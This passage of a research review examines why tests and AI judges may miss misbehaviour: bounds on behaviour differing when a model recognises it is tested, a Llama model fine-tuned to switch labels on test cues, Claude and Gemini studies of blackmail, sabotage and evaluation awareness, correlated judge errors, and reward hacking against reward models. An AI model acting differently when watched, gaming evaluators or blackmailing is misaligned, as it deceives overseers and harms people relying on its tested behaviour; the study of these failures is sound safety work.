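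Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far an agent's behaviour under test can differ from its behaviour in real use. Let $I$ be the information, in nats, that the agent's observations carry about whether it is being tested or is in real use, when both are equally likely. The probability of any given behaviour can then differ between the two by at most $\sqrt{2I}$. A signal that lets the agent recognise tests 60% of the time and real use 60% of the time carries 0.02 nats, so the difference is at most 20 percentage points. The limit is 51 points at 75% accuracy and 86 points at 90%.

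Making tests resemble real use therefore reduces how much an agent's behaviour can differ between the two, but an agent that responds to a rare signal can still do harm. A signal that never occurs in tests and occurs in 5% of real uses carries slightly less than 0.02 nats of information, yet it would let an agent behave perfectly in every test and badly in one real use out of 20.

A simulation shows how large the difference can become with a clear signal. Two agents crossed a grid containing deadly lava, and guardrails lined the bridge in every test layout. One agent avoided the lava whether or not there were guardrails, while the other took a risky shortcut when it saw few of them. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In simulated deployment, where guardrails were present only half the time, the first failed 0.024% of the time and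 the second 48.4%.

Santos-Grueiro then built a similar policy into Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta. After fine-tuning on about 1,500 examples, the model gave one harmless label when told it was being tested and another when told it was deployed. It chose the right label every time on new prompts that included the same statements. Anyone who saw only the prompts announced as tests, and the model's answers to them, could not have told it apart from a model that always gives the first label.

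The switch depended heavily on the wording of the announcements. When Santos-Grueiro rephrased them, the model gave the right label in only 16% of cases and no valid label in two-thirds of cases. The demonstration shows that an ordinary language model can learn a policy of this kind, but not that models acquire such policies when nobody trains them to.

### Whether training favours the honest agent

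Real training probably favours some agents over others that score equally well, because some policies are easier to learn. If honest or aligned policies are easier, the second result of Friedl and colleagues matters less in practice. Santos-Grueiro replies that a preference for simple policies offers little protection, because Llama learned its switch so readily. This reply is weak because the training examples contained both behaviours, so no policy without a switch could have fitted them. A model trained only on good behaviour could fit its examples with a simpler policy that has no switch.

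Simplicity could also favour the simulator. The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ways of making training favour the direct translator, received 197 proposals, and found counterexamples to the main families. One idea was to reward a reporter whose answers change with the model's internal state, since a translator distinguishes a stolen diamond from a safe one even when the footage is identical. But a simulator can use the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations that fit the footage. Another idea was to penalise a reporter for reading too much of the internal state. That fails when predicting what a person will believe takes less information than working out what is true.

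Many of these counterexamples include the assumption that simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating. The Alignment Research Center describes some of its assumptions as pessimistic. The contest gives developers a reason not to count on a bias towards honesty, but it can't show which way real training is biased.

Experiments on Anthropic's models give more direct evidence, though about misconduct rather than honest reporting. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. It misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. Training it on transcripts in which the AI also reasoned about its values reduced the rate to about 3%,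 and a larger set of these transcripts reduced it to about 1%.

The researchers also tried training material that looked quite different, conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. This worked as well on the original test with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model did better on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour.

The comparison supports both sides of the argument. Two models that did about equally well on the dilemmas behaved differently elsewhere, so the developers could not tell from a good score on that test which kind of model they had. But the choice of training material influenced which kind they got, so training was not indifferent. The developers also learned of this influence by experiment, which matters because Friedl and colleagues define indifference by what the developers know.

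One of the failed attempts looks like a shared error. Kutasov and colleagues used Anthropic's preference model, a kind of reward model, to select the training transcripts. This worked even worse than selecting them with a language model that checked for misconduct. They suspect that the preference model, which was similar to Claude, had a poor sense of how an AI should behave in these dilemmas. The successful method is also vulnerable to shared errors, because Claude drafted and revised the advice. An ethical mistake common to Claude models could have entered the training material, and an automated assessment might have missed it.

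Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, also improved behaviour on a test that looked nothing like the documents. Combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, the documents cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%. Improvements from the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training itself targeted harmlessness. It is less clear whether such gains survive long training on unrelated tasks. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (2026), which describes AI agents developing fixes of this general kind, did not test this.

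*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives a less favourable account. Lindsey, writing for the Anthropic team that studies the internal workings of the company's models, reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts may differ partly because Kutasov and colleagues highlight the methods that worked best, while Lindsey's team investigates cases where models misbehaved.

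The two accounts are compatible. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on dilemmas resembling the test, had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand why their better methods work. Training therefore has biases, some of which favour alignment, but developers can't yet predict reliably where a given method's effects will carry over. Neither source tested whether a model honestly reports facts that its evaluator cannot check, which is the situation that Friedl and colleagues' proofs cover.

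### What recognising a test does to behaviour

Santos-Grueiro's theorem leaves open whether a sensitive agent behaves better or worse under test. Many people assume it behaves better, and some evidence supports them. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn describes an experiment that Anthropic ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model misbehaved more often and was less likely to mention that it was being tested.

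Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports in *Models may behave worse when eval aware* (2026) that Gemini sometimes took undesired actions even after reasoning explicitly that the situation was contrived, and that in some cases this reasoning made such actions more frequent. Gemini typically treated the situation as a puzzle that called for an unconventional solution, or as a simulation without consequences, rather than as a test of alignment.

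OpenAI's results suggest that what a model is told about a test's purpose affects its performance more than being told that it is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose shifted its performance substantially, in opposite directions.

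These findings are consistent with the theorem, which requires only that behaviour can depend on the signal. They also show that a developer can't assume test results always make the agent look better than it is and mark them down by a fixed amount, because some tests make some models look worse.

Measuring the sensitivity is also difficult. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's investigators found internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic published little about whether this made the choices better or worse.

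What a model writes about tests does not reliably show whether it behaves differently when tested. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints, a harmless kind of code annotation, more often when a task looked like a test. They then removed every detectable mention of testing from the models' reasoning. The difference in behaviour remained, at 7% in their main model and 65% in a smaller one.

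Developers can also make tests harder to distinguish from real use. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and Ho (2026) gave Gemini coding tasks in Google's alignment research code, with opportunities to pursue goals nobody had given it. Gemini rarely showed awareness of being tested and did not scheme unless the prompt gave it a hidden goal or encouraged it to act more independently. Under Santos-Grueiro's bound, a result from such a test is more informative about real use than the same result from an obviously artificial test, provided that Gemini wasn't often aware of being tested without showing it.

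### Differences that no test shows

Both proofs concern agents that behave differently in some situations. The tests miss the difference because they don't cover those situations, or because the evaluator can't score the answers correctly there. The difference can therefore matter in practice even though no test can show it. If two agents would behave identically in every possible situation, including real use, any remaining difference between them wouldn't matter in practice.

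Friedl and colleagues describe an agent trained to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every training label is right, the agent may have learned either to recognise correct code or to predict what the engineer would say. Given a program with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice, an agent that recognises correct code would reject it, while one that predicts the engineer's judgement would approve it. A test marked by the engineer would favour the agent that approves the program, even though a user who runs it would still encounter the fault.

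A fact that is latent now may become observable later. Astronomers inferred that Neptune existed from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in 1846 Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope, about one degree from its calculated position. Developers may likewise obtain a better instrument or wait until the faulty program fails, but by then the agent may have approved many other programs.

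Evidence from inside the model might reveal the difference sooner. Santos-Grueiro's theorem covers only inputs and outputs, and two agents that give the same answers may compute them differently.

The objection is strongest when an agent's work stays within the tested range and the agent doesn't change its behaviour when tested. An agent that sorts invoices of a kind its developers have checked thousands of times has few opportunities to behave differently than it did in tests. The objection is weakest for questions that people can't answer or check themselves, which are also the questions where an agent's knowledge would be most useful and an evaluator is most likely to be wrong.

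## Measurements of how often models are wrong together

Proofs can show that shared errors may stay hidden, but not how common those errors are. Researchers measure their frequency by giving many models the same set of questions with known answers and comparing the mistakes.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. To exclude that agreement, Kim, Garg and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025). They took multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards: 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM, and 349 models on 12,032 questions from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models.

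When two models both answered a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each HELM question has three wrong options, so random mistakes would coincide a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 42.3% of the time, against 12.7% by chance.

These chance rates assume that every wrong option is equally likely to be chosen. Many models would choose a very plausible wrong option even if they had nothing in common, and a mistake in the answer key would make two correct models appear to share an error.

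More accurate models agreed more often when wrong. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average chose the same wrong option about 13.5 percentage points more often, while having the same developer added 2.2 points. On Hugging Face, higher accuracy added about 5 points, a shared developer 6.6 and a shared architecture 7.6. More accurate models also made more similar errors when 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, so the multiple-choice format can't fully explain the pattern.

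Shared wrong answers distort the scores that one model gives another. A judge that marks answers correct when they match its own accepts every wrong answer the two models share and rejects the right answers it missed itself. If the judge gets 80 of 100 questions right, the agent gets 60 right, and both get 15 wrong, then both are right on 55 and only the agent is right on 5. If they give the same wrong answer on a third of the 15 questions they both miss, the judge accepts 55 + 5 = 60 answers, which happens to equal the number the agent got right. If they do so on 60% of them, it accepts 55 + 9 = 64. On HELM, Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same developer, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

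Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, kept all the questions and corrected for accuracy instead. Their measure of similarity, CAPA, is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

$c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models choose the same option. The baseline $c_{\text{exp}}$ is that probability for two independent models with the same accuracies whose mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options. With four options, two models that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 65.3% of questions by chance ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2/3$). If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is 0.42.

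Goel and colleagues then had nine judges mark written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that were more similar to it. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because better models also tend to resemble a good judge. But the relationship remained when they controlled for accuracy, with partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model got 51% right on multiple-choice versions of the questions, compared with 41% for Qwen2.5-7B.

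Goel and colleagues also report that models' mistakes become more similar as capability rises, which agrees with the regression on HELM. Replacing a weak judge with a strong one may therefore reduce the total number of errors but increase the share of remaining errors that match the agent's.

### What a panel loses

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measures how much shared errors weaken a panel of model judges. Kohli gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their majority label served as the correct answer. Individual judges were wrong 28% to 36% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 judges with independent errors.

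Kohli also simulated nine judges that had the same individual error patterns but voted independently. Their majority was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72% for the real judges' majority. Three other tasks gave similar results.

| Task | Effective number of judges | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main set (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
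| Sentence pairs, second set (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better of two answers (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the main set, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Unanimity was a weak guarantee of correctness, since 29 of the 319 unanimous labels (9%) were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected for independent judges. Changing the prompt's wording or the order of the labels made almost no difference, but asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

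Some of the panel's "errors" may be defensible readings of sentence pairs that people disagreed about. This can't explain all of the correlation, because the errors correlated at 0.44 on RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers.

Judges with different designs can make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared language-model judges with two "decision models", Jev and Decider. The language models reason before they answer, while the decision models only return probabilities for a fixed set of answers. Both kinds scored essays, dialogues and chatbot replies against written criteria. On all seven datasets with graded scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human ratings.

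Rao and Callison-Burch then took the 12 wrong verdicts in each collection that Jev was most confident in. Three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts on these items, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. The expected rates account for general habits such as harsh marking, because they are based on how often each judge gave the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human score. The human scores are a less reliable standard, because in collections with several raters per item, the raters had disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors.

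Numerical estimates also show the direction and size of an error. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open models to estimate quantities and measured each error in powers of ten. Combining thirty answers from one model typically reduced the error by only 1.7%. If the answers to each question had been unbiased, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. A model's answers to the same question varied little compared with the error they shared.

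Different models shared much of this error. Their average errors on each question correlated at 0.60 to 0.69, even after adjusting for the fact that all 15 models tended to pull estimates towards about a million. Three rounds of debate among copies of a model cut the spread of their answers by 93% but left the error they had in common almost unchanged.

### Two evaluators and one false claim

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied the smallest possible panel. They define false agreement as the event that two evaluators both accept the same false claim. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of false claims that the two evaluators accept, and $\rho$ the correlation between their errors. The rate of false agreement is then

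$$FA = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The product $p_1p_2$ is the rate at which independent errors would coincide, and the other term is the covariance of the two errors. If one evaluator accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%, the false-agreement rate is 0.5% when their errors are independent and 2.5% when the errors have a correlation of 0.3. At 2.5%, the evaluators disagree on only about half of the better one's mistakes. The rate reaches its maximum of 5% at a correlation of 0.69, when the weaker evaluator accepts every false claim that the better one accepts.

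All three inputs to the formula require an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues show that a developer can establish part of the false-agreement rate without one:

1. Pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true. Their example pairs the claim that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two with the claim that it is larger.
2. Ask each evaluator about the two claims separately.
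3. Count the pairs in which both evaluators accept both claims. Each evaluator has then accepted a false claim, and it is the same one.
4. Divide by the number of pairs. Since each pair contains one false claim, the result is a lower bound on false agreement.

If two evaluators both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and both also accept the true claim in 6 of those 10, then false agreement is 10% and the bound is 6%.

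The bound doesn't count shared flips, in which both evaluators accept the false claim and reject the true one, because neither evaluator contradicts itself or the other. If the answer key for the pair of claims were reversed, the same verdicts would be correct, so you can't tell from the verdicts alone whether both evaluators are right or both are wrong. Afrin and Shihab proved the same limit for panel scores.

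Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. On three of their datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false. The bound, which doesn't use labels, gave a minimum of 2% to 11% for this share. These figures are corrected for the models' tendency to answer "yes", which produces many contradictions and so makes the bound look more effective.

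The bound is less informative for a more consistent evaluator. If the evaluator rarely contradicts itself, nearly all its false acceptances are flips, and the bound approaches zero however often the evaluator is wrong. The bound also depends on well-formed pairs, because if both claims in a pair are true, two evaluators that correctly accept both would count as sharing an error.

### More accurate but no more independent

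The same study compared models' answers with linear probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true. A model might represent a claim as false and still accept it in its answer, so a probe could catch errors that can't be detected from the answers alone. Gorbett and colleagues adjusted the answers so that each model accepted as many claims as its probe did, and then split false agreement into its two terms.

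| | Models' answers | Probes of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from error rates alone | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Added by correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| False agreement | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Correlation between errors | 0.25 | 0.28 |

Nearly all the improvement came from fewer errors, and the remaining errors were at least as correlated as before. The comparison also favours the probes somewhat, because the researchers trained them on labelled claims but used the models' answers without such training.

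Pairing models from different families made their errors less correlated but hardly reduced false agreement. The correlation between probe errors fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35 and false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Correlation accounts for less than half of false agreement, so a modest reduction in correlation lowers false agreement by about one percentage point. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%.

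Kohli's panel showed a similarly small family effect. Pairs of judges from the same family had error correlations only about 0.05 higher than other pairs. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from competing companies. A developer would learn more by testing a particular pair of models on labelled examples than by checking who made them.

Activations were more useful for finding individual shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to take the claims that both probes accepted and rank them by how likely they were to be false. On simple factual statements, the top tenth of the ranking contained 78% of the false agreements. This fell to 38% when they trained the detector on other datasets. Using both models' activations worked no better than using those of the better single model, which suggests that the detector picked up each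 model's own signs of error rather than a pattern that appears only when two models fail together.

### Hard questions or common blind spots

Models can fail on the same questions without sharing a defect. If every model fails on exactly the hardest tenth of questions, their errors coincide perfectly. Researchers disagree about how much of the measured correlation comes from question difficulty, largely because they measure difficulty differently.

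Kohli measured each item's difficulty by how much the 100 human labellers disagreed about it. The simulation of independent judges sorted items into three levels of difficulty and gave each judge its own error pattern at each level. Difficulty accounted for only 6.8% of the gap between real and independent panels on the main set, or 13.5% with ten levels. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, the average correlation between judges' errors fell from 0.39 to 0.06. Even on the 179 items where at least 80% of labellers agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

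*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion using a much larger collection of 395 models and 27,842 questions. The median CAPA between models was 0.498. After an adjustment for difficulty, the median correlation between their remaining errors was −0.018. The two numbers measure different things, so the adjustment alone does not explain the drop, but almost no correlation remained after it. In a new test of ten models on 1,500 fresh questions, a small dependence of 0.068 remained between families.

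Zinner's adjustment estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. It uses an item-response model, a tool from educational testing, in which the chance that model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(a_i\theta_j + d_i),$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ how easy the question is, and $a_i$ how sharply it separates able models from weak ones. The fit treats a question that most models miss as hard, whatever the reason. Suppose all the models learned the same false statement from the web and therefore fail on ten questions that most people could answer. The fit would label those ten questions very hard and find no unexplained correlation.

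In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) tested this problem directly by reanalysing the leaderboard data behind the 2025 findings. Nikhil Garg also co-authored *Correlated Errors*. When they added difficulty to the statistical model, the correlations shrank greatly and some became slightly negative, much as in Zinner's result.

They then varied which models they included in the fit. When they included only OpenAI's models, the models' errors appeared independent. As they added models from other companies, correlations among the OpenAI models emerged. The same happened with 40 random forests, a type of prediction program, trained on the same income data. When the researchers analysed the forests alone, the forests' errors looked unrelated, because the fit attributed everything they all got wrong to difficult cases. Adding other kinds of program, which got some of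 those cases right, revealed the errors the forests had in common.

Jo and colleagues also prove that any pattern of joint success and failure is compatible with independent errors if the analyst assumes that questions have enough hidden properties. Whether models share errors "beyond difficulty" therefore depends on what counts as difficulty and on which models are used to define it. They conclude that the HELM data can't show whether models share such errors. The Hugging Face models clustered by developer and model family but not by subject skill, which Jo and colleagues take as evidence of some real common structure.

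Zinner's near-zero correlation could therefore reflect either ordinary difficulty or a blind spot that nearly all 395 models share. Kohli's measure can separate the two better because it comes from people, who may not share the models' blind spots. But the measure is crude, since disagreement among people reflects ambiguity as well as difficulty, and items within one level can still differ a lot, so 6.8% is probably too low. The numerical estimates in Fortuna and Bertalanič's study add a little evidence that difficulty is not the only cause, because a hard question would not necessarily push every model's guess in the same direction. But a misleading question could, and Fortuna and Bertalanič say that their data do not identify the cause.

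When a developer uses two evaluators as a check, the cause of their shared errors doesn't change the false-agreement rate, but it does affect the choice of remedy. If the questions are hard, a more capable evaluator should help, even one with similar training. If the models learned the same falsehood, greater capability may not help, and the developer needs information that did not come from the same training data.

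### Judges that favour their own family

A judge's errors can also depend on which model wrote the answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did. All eight judges favoured their own answers, including some judges whose answers were among the weakest.

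Comparing how different judges rank the same answer holds its quality fixed. Telling judges who wrote each answer slightly reduced the bias, by 0.09 positions, so open favouritism does not explain it. The bias was smaller in simulated patient consultations, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, looked for the same effect between different models of one family. Models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judged pairs of answers, and no model judged its own. Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst, so even a fair Qwen judge would have favoured Qwen. A test that ignored this difference, and checked only whether judges preferred their own family's answers to those of other families, made Qwen look strongly biased, at 16 percentage points, and Yi unbiased.

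Awuni and colleagues compared how much support different judges gave the same model's answers. Qwen's answers received 62.0% of the available support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other judges, a difference of 7.6 points. For Yi the figures were 49.7% and 42.1%, the same difference. Judges from all four model families favoured their own family's answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 points, and adding human judgements of quality to the analysis did not weaken the effect.

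Familiar wording may explain much of the family effect. Judges assigned about twice the probability to each word or word fragment in their own family's answers, and adjusting for that difference reduced the estimated effect by 61%. This is an association and does not establish that familiar wording causes the effect. Still, an agent from the same family as its judge would tend to write text to which the judge assigns high probability, even without being trained against that judge.

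Judges do not always favour models from their own family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, while a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) used human ratings to control for quality and found no significant preference for any of three model families. The effect seems most consistent when a model judges its own answers. When it judges other models in its family, the effect is small enough that the task and the choice of models can hide or reverse it.

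### What fixed questions leave out

In all these studies, the researchers chose the questions or claims in advance, and no agent learned from the verdicts or kept only the answers that scored best. The results therefore describe errors on an audit distribution. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated when one model checks text that another generated.

Selection raises the risk for a pair of evaluators, as it does for one. Suppose a false claim has a 9.1% chance of passing both evaluators, the rate for the probes. If an agent submits ten false claims and the outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one passes both is $1 - 0.909^{10}$, or 61%.

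Failure rates also depend on the inputs, so a fixed set of questions can understate or overstate them. When Zinner gave models inputs with severely conflicting instructions, joint failures became 4.3 times as common. Kohli's items may overstate the rates, because two-thirds came from the sentence pairs on which people disagreed moderately or strongly, and a judge's everyday work may contain fewer such cases.

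A low rate of false agreement on a fixed set of claims gives no upper limit on the rate after training, because training changes which claims the evaluators judge.

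## Experiments that train an agent against a learned evaluator

To find out how training affects shared errors, researchers train an agent to score well with a learned evaluator, then check its new answers with a different method. They learn less if that method shares the evaluator's errors.

### A larger reward model in place of people

In 2022, Gao and colleagues simulated human raters with a large "gold" reward model, which labelled pairs of answers to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised against a proxy and measured the result with the gold model. With enough optimisation, the gold score began to fall while the proxy score kept rising. This effect was weaker with larger proxies and with proxies trained on more comparisons.

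Developers usually test a reward model by how often it picks the better of two answers on a fixed set. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used the gold-model design to ask how well this accuracy predicts the outcome of training. They made ten reward models from Llama-3-8B, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Each model in turn played the gold model while the other nine served as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair they calculated how much of the possible improvement the agent achieved:

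$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_0)}.$$

Here $J$ is the average gold score, $\pi_0$ is the starting agent, and the other two policies are one agent optimised against the proxy and one optimised against the gold model.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this measure was 0.75 for best-of-K selection and 0.61 for training. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce agents of quite different quality. Using test answers written by the starting model lowered the correlation to 0.64 for selection and raised it to 0.65 for training. For training, accuracy was a better predictor when the test compared highly ranked answers with middling ones, probably because a trained agent's answers are mostly in the high range.

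### Twenty-five reward models

Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether reward models with a common origin make the same mistakes when someone optimises against them. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries faithful to the source.

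The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out data. The largest averaged 71.4% on the Reddit task, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on the Reddit and assistant tasks.

The researchers then had the other reward models score each model's picks. Models that shared its pretraining seed scored the picks clearly higher than models with a different seed, and the gap did not disappear in larger models. Sharing a pretraining run therefore led models to overrate each other's choices. The experiment probably understates the effect of a common origin, because even the models with different seeds had the same architecture and were trained on the same preference data and web text.

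Averaging five reward models helped more when each had its own pretraining seed. On the Reddit task, the summary selected by a single large reward model beat the starting agent's summary 85.3% of the time. The rate was 87.3% when selection used the average of five reward models that shared a pretraining seed, and 90% with five that each had their own.

Every member of the more diverse ensemble failed to penalize some faults. After the assistant was trained against this ensemble, about half of its answers contained lists, compared with 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human comparisons. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied much more from the posts. Summaries from the model trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers.

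These figures measure drift from the human-rated answers, which isn't always a loss of quality, since some questions are best answered with a list. But people had shown no preference for lists, so the reward models' higher scores for them did not reflect a human preference in the data. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the models in an ensemble give usefully different scores to answers close to their training data, but can all extrapolate in the same wrong way to answers further from it, which averaging can't correct.

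The study also compared two gold judges. One was a larger T5 reward model fine-tuned on the same preference data as the smaller reward models. The other was PaLM 2, a general language model that was not trained on that data and was used to choose the better of two answers. PaLM 2's verdicts showed more cases in which further training made the agent worse. The fine-tuned judge apparently missed part of the decline because it was trained on the same comparisons as the smaller reward models.

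A simulation with a gold model misses errors in a similar way. The proxy learns the gold model's errors from the labels that model provides and can pass them on to the agent, and the final measurement then counts them as improvements.

### A length penalty that cost accuracy

Developers who discover that an evaluator overrates some feature, such as length, often correct the score for it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested what an agent does after such a correction. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading open reward model, and charged the agent for every token (a word or part of a word):

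$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n(y)}{100},$$

where $n(y)$ is the number of tokens in the answer. They ran penalties of $\lambda = 0$, 4 and 8 with four random seeds each, for twelve runs in total. At the highest penalty, an answer 50 tokens shorter gains four points.

Each run took 600 steps on prompts from the public UltraFeedback collection, with a learning rate of $3\times10^{-5}$ and a KL coefficient $\beta$ of 0.02. For each prompt, the agent wrote four answers of up to 256 tokens, and the training algorithm, GRPO, made those that scored above the group's average more likely. The researchers trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA).

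They then tested the agents on questions with known answers and asked them to state their confidence on the open questions.

| | Starting model | No penalty | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy, multiple choice (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy, open questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
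| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Training without a penalty left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. A developer who checked only answer length and multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded the correction worked.

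The agent became more overconfident mainly because it was wrong more often. Without a penalty, its average confidence on open questions exceeded its accuracy by 24 percentage points. At the highest penalty the gap was 43 points, and lower accuracy accounted for 15 of the 19 added points. The size of the drop in accuracy is uncertain because the 95% interval at the highest penalty is wide (29% to 52%), but that whole interval is below the one for no penalty (53% to 58%). At the middle penalty, the changes in confidence and accuracy were within or close to the noise.

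Reward models favour confident answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one in this experiment. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. Hedges add words, so a length penalty further rewards the agent for dropping them.

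Lamparth and colleagues propose this as the mechanism, but they did not test whether confidence contributed more to the agent's scores after the penalty. Dropping hedges also doesn't explain why the agent got fewer answers right. The experiment used only one agent, one reward model and one set of training prompts, so results may differ for other combinations. In an earlier experiment that the paper cites, agents trained with a similar penalty still exploited the reward model, but through over-cautious refusals.

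### What can happen when developers correct one bias

Lamparth and colleagues classify such results by comparing an agent trained against the original evaluator with one trained against the corrected evaluator. They check whether average target quality rose or fell, and whether any other spurious feature changed. A feature is spurious if it adds no information about target quality once the other features are known.

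| Target quality | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The length penalty led to harmful substitution, if accuracy on open questions stands for target quality and stated confidence counts as spurious.

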